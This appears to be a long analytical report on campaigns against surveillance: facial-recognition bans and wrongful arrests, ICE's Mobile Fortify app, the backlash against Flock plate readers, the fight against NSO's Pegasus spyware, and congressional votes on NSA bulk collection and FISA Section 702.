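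A ban has been harder to win in New York City. According to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, the city's police ran more than 22,000 facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019, so a ban would take away a tool detectives regularly use. Ban the Scan is a coalition of 27 organisations, including Amnesty International and the New York Civil Liberties Union. It has a public petition and bills in the city council and the state legislature. The bills would also cover landlords and businesses, partly because Madison Square Garden had used facial recognition to turn lawyers away.

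### Why false matches become arrests

The best-known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition came in January 2020, eight months after the San Francisco vote. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for robbing a watch store more than a year earlier, because software used by the state police had linked the store's footage to his driving-licence photo. Police held him for 30 hours, Digital Trends reported. The ACLU sued on his behalf, and under the settlement, Detroit officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up.

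The settlement rules out this combination because a line-up can seem to confirm a match without testing it. The software picks someone who resembles the suspect. If police show that person's photo to a witness alongside photos of people who look less like the suspect, the witness will probably choose it. According to Yu and Wessler, line-ups tainted this way led to at least seven wrongful arrests. An officer who compares the two pictures by eye can also mistake the lookalike for the suspect.

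The use of facial recognition can also go undisclosed, as it did in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother. In 2019 and 2020, somebody impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. The police concealed their reliance on the software when they applied for an arrest warrant. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

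She was the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list of publicly known wrongful arrests, as of April 2026. Most of the fourteen are Black. When the ACLU (2024) commented on federal policy two years earlier, every known case involved a Black person. One reason is that the software makes more mistakes with some groups. In a letter published by EPIC (2025), 25 organisations cited studies, including federal tests, that found higher error rates for women and people of colour. The gap has narrowed to very small differences in the top-ranked algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

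Equal error rates would not produce equal harm, though, because software can falsely match only people whose photographs are in its database. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) points out that heavier policing of Black and Latino neighbourhoods also affects who ends up in the databases.

### Is a ban better than a warning?

Police departments often tell officers to treat a match as a lead and investigate further before arresting anyone. In 2019 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposed San Francisco's ban, arguing that oversight and guidance would prevent misuse while letting police keep a useful tool. Supporters of police use called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake. The known numbers partly support them, since fourteen wrongful arrests nationwide is very few compared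 with the 22,000 searches in New York alone.

But the list is certainly incomplete, because a suspect may never learn that software suggested their name. It leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. He later showed that he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit also illustrates how weak warnings are. Under Florence police policy, a match alone was already not enough to establish a suspect's identity, but Osorio alleges that the detective relied on one anyway. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

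Campaigners reply that officers can follow the warning and still get the wrong person. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that the extra steps police take often make the problem worse, most clearly through tainted line-ups. The ACLU adds that people tend to trust computer results. These arguments are good evidence for rules like Detroit's, which Indiana has also put into state law. They are weaker evidence for a total ban, because a rule could require police to find independent evidence, such as proof that the suspect was in the state where the crime happened.

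The argument for a total ban rests more on the danger of surveillance than on the software's errors. Hofer said in 2019 that his biggest concern was that facial recognition would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". Greater accuracy would help a government identify protesters. A campaign based only on bias and false matches would gradually become less persuasive as the software improved.

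### Two places that changed their minds

Virginia and New Orleans loosened their rules within two years. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. The legislature did so in 2022, with conditions on accuracy and permitted uses. New Orleans banned the technology in late 2020, but in 2022 its council let police request searches when investigating violent crime.

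New Orleans police also benefited from live identification, which the council had not approved. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA, a private non-profit, had been scanning faces with its own network of street cameras and sending alerts to officers' phones when it spotted someone on a watchlist. The police chief had paused the alerts in April. A rule about what the department itself may do was easy to get around because the police neither owned the cameras nor ran the searches. San Francisco's ordinance has a similar gap, because it lets private parties share what their cameras find during an investigation.

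### Mobile Fortify

Federal agents can get around a city's ban without a private partner. Since May 2025, ICE agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs a person's face or fingerprints, and the app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection, whose software returns possible matches and biographical details. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes the app as a faster way to confirm identities in the field, where agents have little information and would otherwise have to check several systems. The inventory also listed the app's testing, impact assessment and appeal process as unfinished, although the app was already in use.

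Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents had used it on American protesters. In their November 2025 letter, the 25 organisations objected that people can't refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens. They also said that ICE agents could apparently treat a match as definitive proof of immigration status even when other evidence contradicted it. They knew of no other American law enforcement agency with such a policy. The organisations asked ICE to stop using the technology in the field and said it would be just as disturbing if it were perfectly accurate.

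Minneapolis is the clearest example of the limits of a local ban. The city is on Ban the Scan's list of places that have banned facial recognition. Yet Gurmu and colleagues describe federal agents using the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify throughout an immigration operation there in early 2026, and recording US citizens as well as immigrants. The city estimated that the operation led to 4,000 arrests.

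A city has little power to stop federal agents from scanning faces. Federal law overrides local law, and courts are wary of local rules that interfere with federal officers' work. Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law* reports that in 2026 a federal judge paused a Philadelphia law requiring federal agents to unmask and display their badges, finding it probably unconstitutional for that reason. An ordinance against federal face scans would very likely meet the same objection.

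Federal face scanning may also spread to local officers. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) describes an internal document, obtained by 404 Media, that outlines ICE's plan to give a version of the app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. This version would search over 250 million records and display an instruction either not to detain the person for ICE or to contact ICE for more information. A city ban should still apply to the city's own officers, because it restricts using the technology as well as buying it. But most American police departments work in places without a ban.

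On 25 September 2026, five members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would prohibit federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and withhold some grants from states that don't pass matching bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). All five are Democrats, and Republicans control Congress, so the bill has little chance for now.

### The revolt against Flock

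Number-plate readers have attracted much broader opposition. Flock Safety's cameras record cars and don't identify the people in them, but a record of where a car goes usually reveals where its owner goes. The digital-rights group Secure Justice counted more than 90 cities and counties that ended contracts with the company in August 2026 alone (Smalley 2026, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*). Jay Stanley of the ACLU called the opposition the biggest grassroots privacy backlash he had seen in more than 20 years (ABC News 2026, *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse*).

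Many of the complaints involve individual officers. Authorities in Kentucky alleged that one officer had used the cameras to track his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times, and the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over alleged misuse. A Los Angeles audit alleged that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. An earlier plate reader had made the same mistake with Denise Green's car.

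Left-leaning and right-leaning places have switched off Flock cameras for similar reasons. Tempe, Arizona, which votes Democratic, did so on 26 August, and the Republican-leaning town of Cave Creek followed three hours later. Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse, but its mayor said the risk was too great. Cave Creek objected that outside agencies could search its data, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*. Also on 26 August, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Flock, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation against it.

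Republican governors have also joined the opposition. Greg Abbott blocked Texas agencies from spending state money on Flock cameras. Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways days after Governor Ron DeSantis said he didn't want a "digital AI surveillance state". San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end its Flock contract after reports that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), a news story reposted by PANA, a local campaign group.

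Flock answers that removing its cameras will leave violent crimes unsolved and missing people unfound, and Tempe's mayor agreed that the cameras had helped his officers. The company says it logs every search and uses software to flag unusual activity for review. It has also cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven. These changes make it harder to reconstruct months of someone's movements, but they do little to stop an officer from checking on an ex-partner every day.

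Ending a contract is also a weaker measure than passing a ban, because a city can sign another one. Some communities have replaced Flock with Axon, a rival supplier (Krome, 2026, *Conservative And Liberal States Seem United In Their Dislike Of Flock Cameras*). Tempe ruled out a replacement. In Los Angeles, the police were still negotiating with Flock in September, but the police commission now requires public input and a vote before any new plate-reader contract. That rule will still apply after the anger at Flock fades, and it works much like the ACLU's model law.

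### Where were the AI-safety groups?

No AI-safety group is among the 27 organisations that the ACLU of Northern California listed in San Francisco, or the 25 that signed the letter against Mobile Fortify. Press accounts of the Flock campaigns don't mention one either. AI-safety groups may still have helped informally, or their members may have given support as individuals, but these sources don't show the two camps campaigning together. The San Francisco vote came almost four years before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, so the absence of AI-safety groups is less surprising there than in 2025 and 2026.

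Public fear of AI played some part in the Flock backlash. Analysts and advocates told ABC News that the cameras' use of AI had deepened people's unease, which drew on a wider worry about AI acting beyond human oversight. Some journalists who cover surveillance would rather keep that worry separate from concerns about surveillance. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle said that the Flock backlash could produce a pro-privacy coalition across party lines, but complained that talk of AI's own motives lets Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "off the hook". That complaint applies much less to warnings about power grabs, which are about what people like Altman might do with AI.

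## What did the campaign against commercial spyware achieve?

Commercial spyware is software sold to governments that takes covert control of a phone or computer, exposing what people say in private. Governments mostly use it on chosen individuals rather than for mass surveillance. Those individuals have included opposition politicians, journalists, prosecutors and judges, the people whom a leader attempting an executive coup would most want to watch. Since 2021, pressure on the industry has led to a US trade blacklist, a presidential order and a court injunction against the best-known seller, the Israeli company NSO Group, but governments are still using the company's software to hack their critics.

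### What Pegasus does to a phone

NSO's main product, Pegasus, infects iPhones and Android phones without the owner noticing. Some attacks work only if the owner opens a link. Others, known as zero-click attacks, work without any action by the owner, by exploiting a flaw in an app that automatically handles incoming calls or messages. In May 2019, NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to target about 1,400 devices, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

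Whoever controls the Pegasus spyware can track an infected phone's location, copy its messages, photos, emails and call records, and secretly turn on its microphone, according to The Independent's *Pegasus*. Encryption in apps such as WhatsApp doesn't prevent this, because it protects messages only while they travel between phones. Pegasus copies them from the phone itself, where the owner has to be able to read them.

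NSO said that Pegasus "leaves no traces whatsoever" and that customers use it only to investigate terrorism and crime. Amnesty International's Security Lab rejected both claims in its *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021). A phone keeps logs of which programs have run, how much data they sent and which web addresses the phone contacted. Investigators search a backup of the phone for program names and addresses already linked to Pegasus. One odd entry proves little, but an innocent explanation is unlikely if the phone contacted a known Pegasus address and an unknown program started seconds later. The method can miss infections, especially on Android phones, which keep fewer useful logs.

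Amnesty also asked Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, to check its work. Citizen Lab examined backups of several phones and agreed that Pegasus had infected them (*Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware*, 2021).

### The leaked list

The forensic work was part of a much larger investigation into a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers, which Forbidden Stories, a journalism non-profit in Paris, had received. Forbidden Stories and Amnesty shared the list with more than 80 journalists from 17 news organisations, who identified the owners of about 1,000 numbers, according to Zero Day's *The NSO “Surveillance List”*. In July 2021 they began publishing their findings as the Pegasus Project.

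Forbidden Stories' *Pegasus Project* reported that the list included the numbers of at least 180 journalists. Axios' *Spyware used to target journalists, activists and world leaders* (2021) reported that the family of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered in 2018, was also on the list. Several other people on it were prime ministers when their numbers were added. Some of the numbers belonged to suspected criminals, and Amnesty International Ireland acknowledged that nothing suggested NSO's customers weren't also using Pegasus against crime and terrorism.

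The consortium believed that NSO's customers had picked out the numbers on the list as possible targets, but a number's presence there didn't prove that anyone had hacked the phone or tried to. To test this belief, Amnesty's lab examined 67 of the phones and found signs of an infection or an attempted one on 37. On some of those, the Pegasus activity began within seconds of the time recorded beside the number on the list, which is the best evidence that the list was connected to Pegasus. The lab could examine only phones whose owners the journalists had found and persuaded to take part, so its results don't show that governments had attacked more than half of the 50,000 phones.

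NSO called the reports false and threatened to sue for defamation. In a statement quoted by The Market Online, it said the numbers had never been on its servers and probably came from "HLR Lookup services". An HLR, or home location register, is a database that a mobile network uses to keep track of its subscribers. Many businesses pay to query these databases for ordinary reasons.

Even if the list was a record of HLR lookups, as NSO suggested, it could still be largely a record of people NSO's customers were considering as targets. According to Transcend's *About the Pegasus Project*, a person with direct knowledge of NSO's systems told the consortium that an HLR lookup is a key step before an attack, because it shows whether a phone is switched on and whether it is in a country where Pegasus is allowed to operate. NSO's explanation also doesn't account for the traces on the phones.

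### The American blacklist

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware companies NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. It did so because foreign governments had used the companies' tools to target officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021). Anyone supplying the companies with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default.

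The listing restricts what NSO can buy and doesn't ban governments from buying Pegasus, but it has still hurt the company. NSO said it was "dismayed" and appealed, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer*. Nearly five years later, Access Now said NSO's main goal was to get off the list.

Candiru's customers, too, have kept using its spyware. In October, eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026) reported that Citizen Lab had traced infections at the broadcaster Al Jazeera to Candiru spyware, which arrived through targeted online advertisements and needed no click. A blacklist also works only against companies that officials can name. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers, who connect the industry's suppliers and buyers, as a gap in current policy because so little is known about them.

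### A presidential order that looks abroad

In March 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14093*, which bars US agencies from using commercial spyware if they determine that it poses a significant security risk to the government or a significant risk of improper use by foreigners. Evidence of improper use includes a foreign government using any of the seller's spyware to intimidate journalists or dissidents. Sales to governments that engage in systematic political repression also count against a company.

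One of six senior officials, such as the attorney general or the director of the CIA, must certify that a product passes before an agency can use it. The same officials can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances, but they must tell the president within 72 hours.

The test is about misuse by foreign governments. An agency doesn't have to show that its own officers won't misuse the spyware against Americans, although other laws, including the Constitution's limits on searches, still apply. The order therefore puts pressure on the international market but gives little protection against a US president who wants to spy on opponents. A president could also revoke it.

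In September 2024 ICE signed a contract for Graphite, phone spyware made by Paragon, a company founded in Israel that presented itself as a more responsible alternative to NSO. The Biden White House soon paused the contract to review whether it complied with the order. In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that Graphite had been used to target about 90 of its users, including journalists, and Paragon's contracts with Italy ended during the scandal that followed. The Trump administration lifted the pause on ICE's contract in August 2025.

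An agency could argue that Paragon's break with Italy counts in the company's favour, because the order tells officials to consider whether a seller has cancelled contracts with abusive customers. But in July 2026 Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was still asking ICE to explain the purchase (CBS News, *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*). He also wanted to know whether the agency had used the spyware inside the United States (Shaw, 2026, *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase*). Peters is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees ICE, yet he had to ask in a letter. This suggests that the order's reporting rules, which require agencies to report to the White House and the intelligence chief, do little to inform Congress.

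### Europe investigates its own governments

After a year-long investigation into EU governments' use of Pegasus and similar spyware, the European Parliament adopted its conclusions in June 2023 by 411 votes to 97. It called on Hungary and Poland to restore the independence of their courts, and on Cyprus, an export hub for spyware, to cancel export licences that broke EU rules. It asked Spain to investigate 47 cases in which it was unclear who had authorised the hacking. It also wanted police to use spyware only in exceptional cases and for a limited time, and to notify the people they had targeted.

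They didn't ask for a permanent ban. The committee's chair, Jeroen Lenaers, said in the European Parliament's *Spyware* that "instead of banning spyware", the EU should make sure its members meet conditions such as approval by a judge and independent oversight.

Parliament couldn't impose even these conditions, because it has no power to propose EU laws. Its *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission* complained that national governments, the Council and the Commission had failed to cooperate fully and were knowingly protecting governments that violated human rights. Five months later the Commission, which does propose laws, had still not formally replied. By then journalists had revealed that someone had targeted Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, with a rival product called Predator. Members voted 425 to 108 for the *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission*,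 which condemned the delay. The EU's 2024 media freedom law restricts the use of spyware on journalists, with exceptions for serious crime, but the EU has not passed the general rules that Parliament wanted.

### The Pall Mall Process

In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort that brings together governments, companies and campaigners to discuss commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, a category that includes spyware. According to the French Foreign Ministry, 21 governments backed a code of practice in April 2025, and Lawfare later put the number at 25. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* is "voluntary and non-binding", according to its first paragraph.

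In November 2026, 14 governments adopted guidelines for the industry as well, under which companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards and stop sales when serious misuse is a credible risk. Companies face no penalties for ignoring the guidelines, and the pressure to comply is supposed to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The United States backed the guidelines, but human rights groups said they fell short (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

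The process could probably matter most in export licensing, because many states already have laws for it. Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) sets out how the code's supporters could apply those laws to intrusion tools. But the same governments also want to buy the tools. The Dutch think tank Clingendael argues in *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side* that rules for the industry matter, but that governments need to begin with their own conduct as customers. Access Now accuses NSO of exploiting the process by misleadingly claiming to take part in it.

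### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp and its parent company, now Meta, sued NSO in October 2019 over the attack on the 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it was immune because it worked for foreign governments, and took that argument unsuccessfully to the US Supreme Court. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had violated federal and Californian computer-hacking laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO's system had sent messages through WhatsApp's servers in California 43 times in May 2019.

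The location of those servers could help other victims. A journalist from El Salvador had been appealing after a court dismissed a suit against NSO on the ground that American courts were an inconvenient place to sue the company. EPIC argued that NSO could no longer make that claim after its own witnesses had testified at a trial in California.

In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. Judge Hamilton found the punitive award excessive and that October limited it to nine times the compensation (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). This left NSO owing about $4.4 million, less than 3% of what the jury had awarded.

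The injunction Hamilton issued at the same time was a more serious threat to NSO. It permanently bars the company from creating WhatsApp accounts or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, and orders it to destroy the code it used for the attacks. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company may have exaggerated, since it was arguing against the order, but an app that billions of people use is a very valuable way into their phones.

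NSO appealed the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction in the meantime, as MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025) reported. In Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in May 2026, eleven organisations, including EFF, Privacy International and Reporters Without Borders, asked the appeals court to uphold the injunction. None of the eleven is an AI-safety group. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed its own brief, and its *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) listed the two sides as still submitting arguments that summer.

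Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of violating it by trying to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). A Meta investigator linked 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO through their registration patterns, devices and connections to known NSO systems, but Meta wouldn't disclose the details because spyware makers could use them to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt because WhatsApp hadn't proved a violation, though she didn't find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. She said WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by withholding evidence.

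Natalia Krapiva of Access Now responded that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Her concern is reasonable, since Apple dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 rather than risk exposing security information. But a court can't punish a company based only on a claim by its opponent's employee. Judges can keep evidence from the public, though NSO's lawyers would normally need to see enough of it to respond.

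### NSO under American ownership

While Hamilton was deciding on the injunction, American investors were buying a controlling stake in NSO. The company confirmed the purchase in October 2025 and has since argued that its work benefits US national security. Access Now and its partners told the appeals court that Pegasus would continue to enable human rights abuses under American owners.

Events in Serbia support them. In *Targeting Democracy* (2026), Citizen Lab found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protest movement. It also reported that Apple had sent a spyware warning to Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor. Starks (2026) reports in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that Đokić's was the first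 Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab had confirmed forensically, and that the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, called the wider campaign the country's biggest wave of spyware surveillance so far. One confirmed case doesn't mean Pegasus has become rare, because researchers find only the infections they are asked to look for.

### Why the moratorium failed

Many campaigners had wanted to go further than any of these measures, with a worldwide moratorium on spyware sales until governments had agreed on rules to protect human rights. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, called for one in 2019, and a group of UN experts repeated the call after the Pegasus Project. In April 2022 Costa Rica became the first government to support a moratorium, but the countries where the industry is concentrated didn't follow.

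A moratorium needed the consent of governments, which are the industry's customers, and many of them see real uses for spyware. Even when announcing the 2026 guidelines, the French Foreign Ministry acknowledged that spyware had helped against organised crime. Governments caught abusing it had a further reason to refuse, as the European Parliament found when it asked them for information. Nearly every exporting country would also have had to join, or companies could have moved to one that hadn't.

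The blacklist required only one government to act, as long as that government controlled technology NSO wanted. The United States also had a selfish reason to act, because foreign governments had used spyware against American officials. The lawsuit required no change of policy, but it did require a victim with evidence on its own servers and enough money to fight for six years. Meta met those conditions much better than a journalist in El Salvador would.

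These advantages also made the results narrow. The injunction protects WhatsApp and its users, but Candiru's customers can still infect devices through advertisements. The president can revoke the executive order, and the Commerce Department can take NSO off the blacklist without a vote in Congress. NSO's American owners may find it easier to lobby for its removal. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) argues that states should work towards a binding, enforceable framework. Governments might more readily accept a framework that regulated their use of spyware than a moratorium, but they would still be writing rules for themselves.

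## How did left and right come to vote together against bulk surveillance?

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about mass surveillance. His disclosures brought together left-wing Democrats and libertarian Republicans in Congress who agreed about little else, and they helped end the NSA's bulk collection of phone records two years later. They have had less success with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allows warrantless collection of foreigners' communications. That collection also captures Americans' communications, and it has continued even though Section 702 lapsed in June 2026.

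### What Snowden revealed

The phone programme relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. A secret court ordered phone companies to give the NSA daily records of their customers' calls, including calls within the United States. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could start with a suspicious number and look up everyone who had been in contact with it, then those people's contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If each person had 100 contacts, with no overlap, those three steps would reach a million people.

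Section 702 gives agencies the content of messages as well. Congress passed it in 2008 to let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies without a separate court order for each person. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). People disagree about whether this is mass surveillance. Agencies select each target individually, but they don't have to suspect the target of wrongdoing, and they also get the messages other people send to the target.

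### From an inbox to an FBI search

Suppose Dana, an American in Ohio, emails an engineer in Istanbul about a job. Long before that, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence will have sent the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification. It sets out the procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court can approve it for up to a year. The judges don't review individual targets, so they never see the engineer's name.

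An NSA analyst decides that the engineer is a foreigner outside the United States who probably has useful intelligence, and selects the engineer's email address. The government has already sent the email provider a directive ordering it to help with the surveillance. The provider hands over the engineer's messages, including the one from Dana. Agencies call this incidental collection, because they weren't targeting Dana.

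The message is then stored in a database. The NSA shares only some targets' communications with the FBI, but if the engineer is one of those targets, an FBI agent can later search for Dana's email address and read the message. The agent needs approval from inside the bureau, but not from a judge. Critics call this a backdoor search because the agent would normally need a warrant to get the same email from Dana's provider.

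### Buying what a court would have to approve

Even if Congress required a warrant for that search, agencies could still buy a lot of data about Dana without one. Critics call this gap the data broker loophole. The company behind a weather app on Dana's phone might record her location and sell it to a broker, who sells it to a government contractor. Federal law restricts what phone and internet companies may hand directly to the government, but it was written before this trade existed and doesn't cover most brokers. In an August 2026 letter to Congress about Section 702, a coalition including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) cited a Vice investigation into how the US military bought location data from ordinary apps.

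The loophole helps explain why the coalition includes both left and right. Location records could show that Dana had visited a mosque, an abortion clinic or a gun show.

### The votes from 2013 to 2024

The coalition's first big test came seven weeks after Snowden's disclosures began. Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, both from Michigan, proposed an amendment to cut off money for collecting the phone records of people who were not under investigation. The Obama administration and the leaders of both parties in the House opposed it. The amendment lost by 12 votes, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour.

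| Date | Measure | House vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Amash-Conyers amendment against bulk phone records | 205–217 | Failed |
| June 2014 | No money for backdoor searches | 293–123 | Passed, then dropped from the final law |
| May 2015 | USA Freedom Act, ending bulk phone records | 338–88 | Became law |
| June 2015 | No money for backdoor searches | 255–174 | Passed, then dropped |
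| June 2016 | No money for backdoor searches | 198–222 | Failed |
| January 2018 | Warrant rule for backdoor searches, with other reforms | 183–233 | Failed |
| April 2024 | Warrant rule for backdoor searches | 212–212 | Failed on the tie |
| April 2024 | Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | 219–199 | Passed the House only |

By 2015 the phone programme was much harder to defend. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In May a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section was also about to expire, so supporters of surveillance needed a new law. The Senate passed the USA Freedom Act by 67 votes to 32. Under the act, phone companies keep the records and the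 government must request them using a specific search term. Amash voted against it because he thought it too weak.

The same watchdog had judged Section 702 valuable, which made it harder to restrict. The House twice voted to cut off money for backdoor searches, but negotiators removed the provision from the final spending laws. A third attempt failed in 2016, four days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando.

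The closest vote came on 12 April 2024, when an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had supported a warrant rule as an ordinary member but voted against it after receiving classified briefings. Del Valle's *House votes to reauthorize FISA, without the warrant requirement amendment* called the result a narrow defeat. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years with 56 changes, many of them to the FBI's internal procedures.

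Five days after the tie, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have closed the data broker loophole by barring agencies from buying records that they would need a court order to demand. The Senate never voted on it.

### What each side wanted

Progressives had long worried about surveillance of protesters, immigrants and Muslims, and libertarians about federal power in general. The FBI then gave both sides new reasons to object. In 2022 the surveillance court found that the bureau had run about 278,000 improper searches for Americans, according to Lawfare. Agents had looked up 133 people arrested during protests over the killing of George Floyd, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

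Many Republicans had also turned against FISA because of the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Its applications to monitor Page were full of errors and omissions. But the FBI filed them under a different part of FISA, which already requires a court order, and judges approved the surveillance four times. A warrant rule for Section 702 would therefore not have protected him.

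Support for reform depends partly on who is president, but many members of the president's own party also vote for it. In 2013, under President Obama, 57% of the Democrats who voted supported the Amash-Conyers amendment to restrict the NSA, compared with 41% of Republicans. In 2024, under President Biden, 40% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans voted for the warrant rule. Republicans' distrust of the FBI after 2016 probably explains much of this reversal.

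The change since Trump's return fits the simple pattern better. Trump called on Congress to "KILL FISA" in 2024 (EPIC, *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To ‘KILL FISA’*, 2026), but by March 2026 he wanted the law renewed. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, voted for the warrant rule in 2024. In December 2025 he still said it was "important to get the warrant requirement" (Bloomberg Government, *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants*, 2025). A few months later he said that 2026 was "a whole different context" and that the 2024 changes had made a huge difference (quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026).

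Some Democrats moved the other way. Dan Goldman of New York, a former prosecutor, voted to renew Section 702 in 2024 because he trusted its safeguards. In *'Unforgivably Cynical'*, *Common Dreams* listed him among the Democrats reconsidering in 2026.

### Do agents need a warrant to read what they already hold?

The main reform bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act (GSRA), would require a court order before agents could read Americans' communications collected under Section 702. The original 2023 version also covered data purchases. The privacy group Restore The Fourth (2026) named three House Democrats, led by Zoe Lofgren, behind the 2026 version and urged members of both parties to join them. The group also backed a similar bill that every Republican and all but two Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee had supported in 2023.

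Intelligence officials answer that the government has collected these messages lawfully, so searching them is not a new intrusion. American courts are divided. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, the surveillance court has rejected the argument that a search for an American needs its own warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. But a federal appeals court gave the argument some support in 2019, as did a district judge in New York in December 2024.

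The officials' practical argument is harder to answer. An agent normally has to show probable cause to get a warrant, and there may be none at the start of an investigation. If a foreign hacker's messages hint at an attack on an American company, the FBI may search for the company's name to warn it, though nobody suspects the company of anything. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that warrant requirements would make intelligence work more difficult, "if not impossible".

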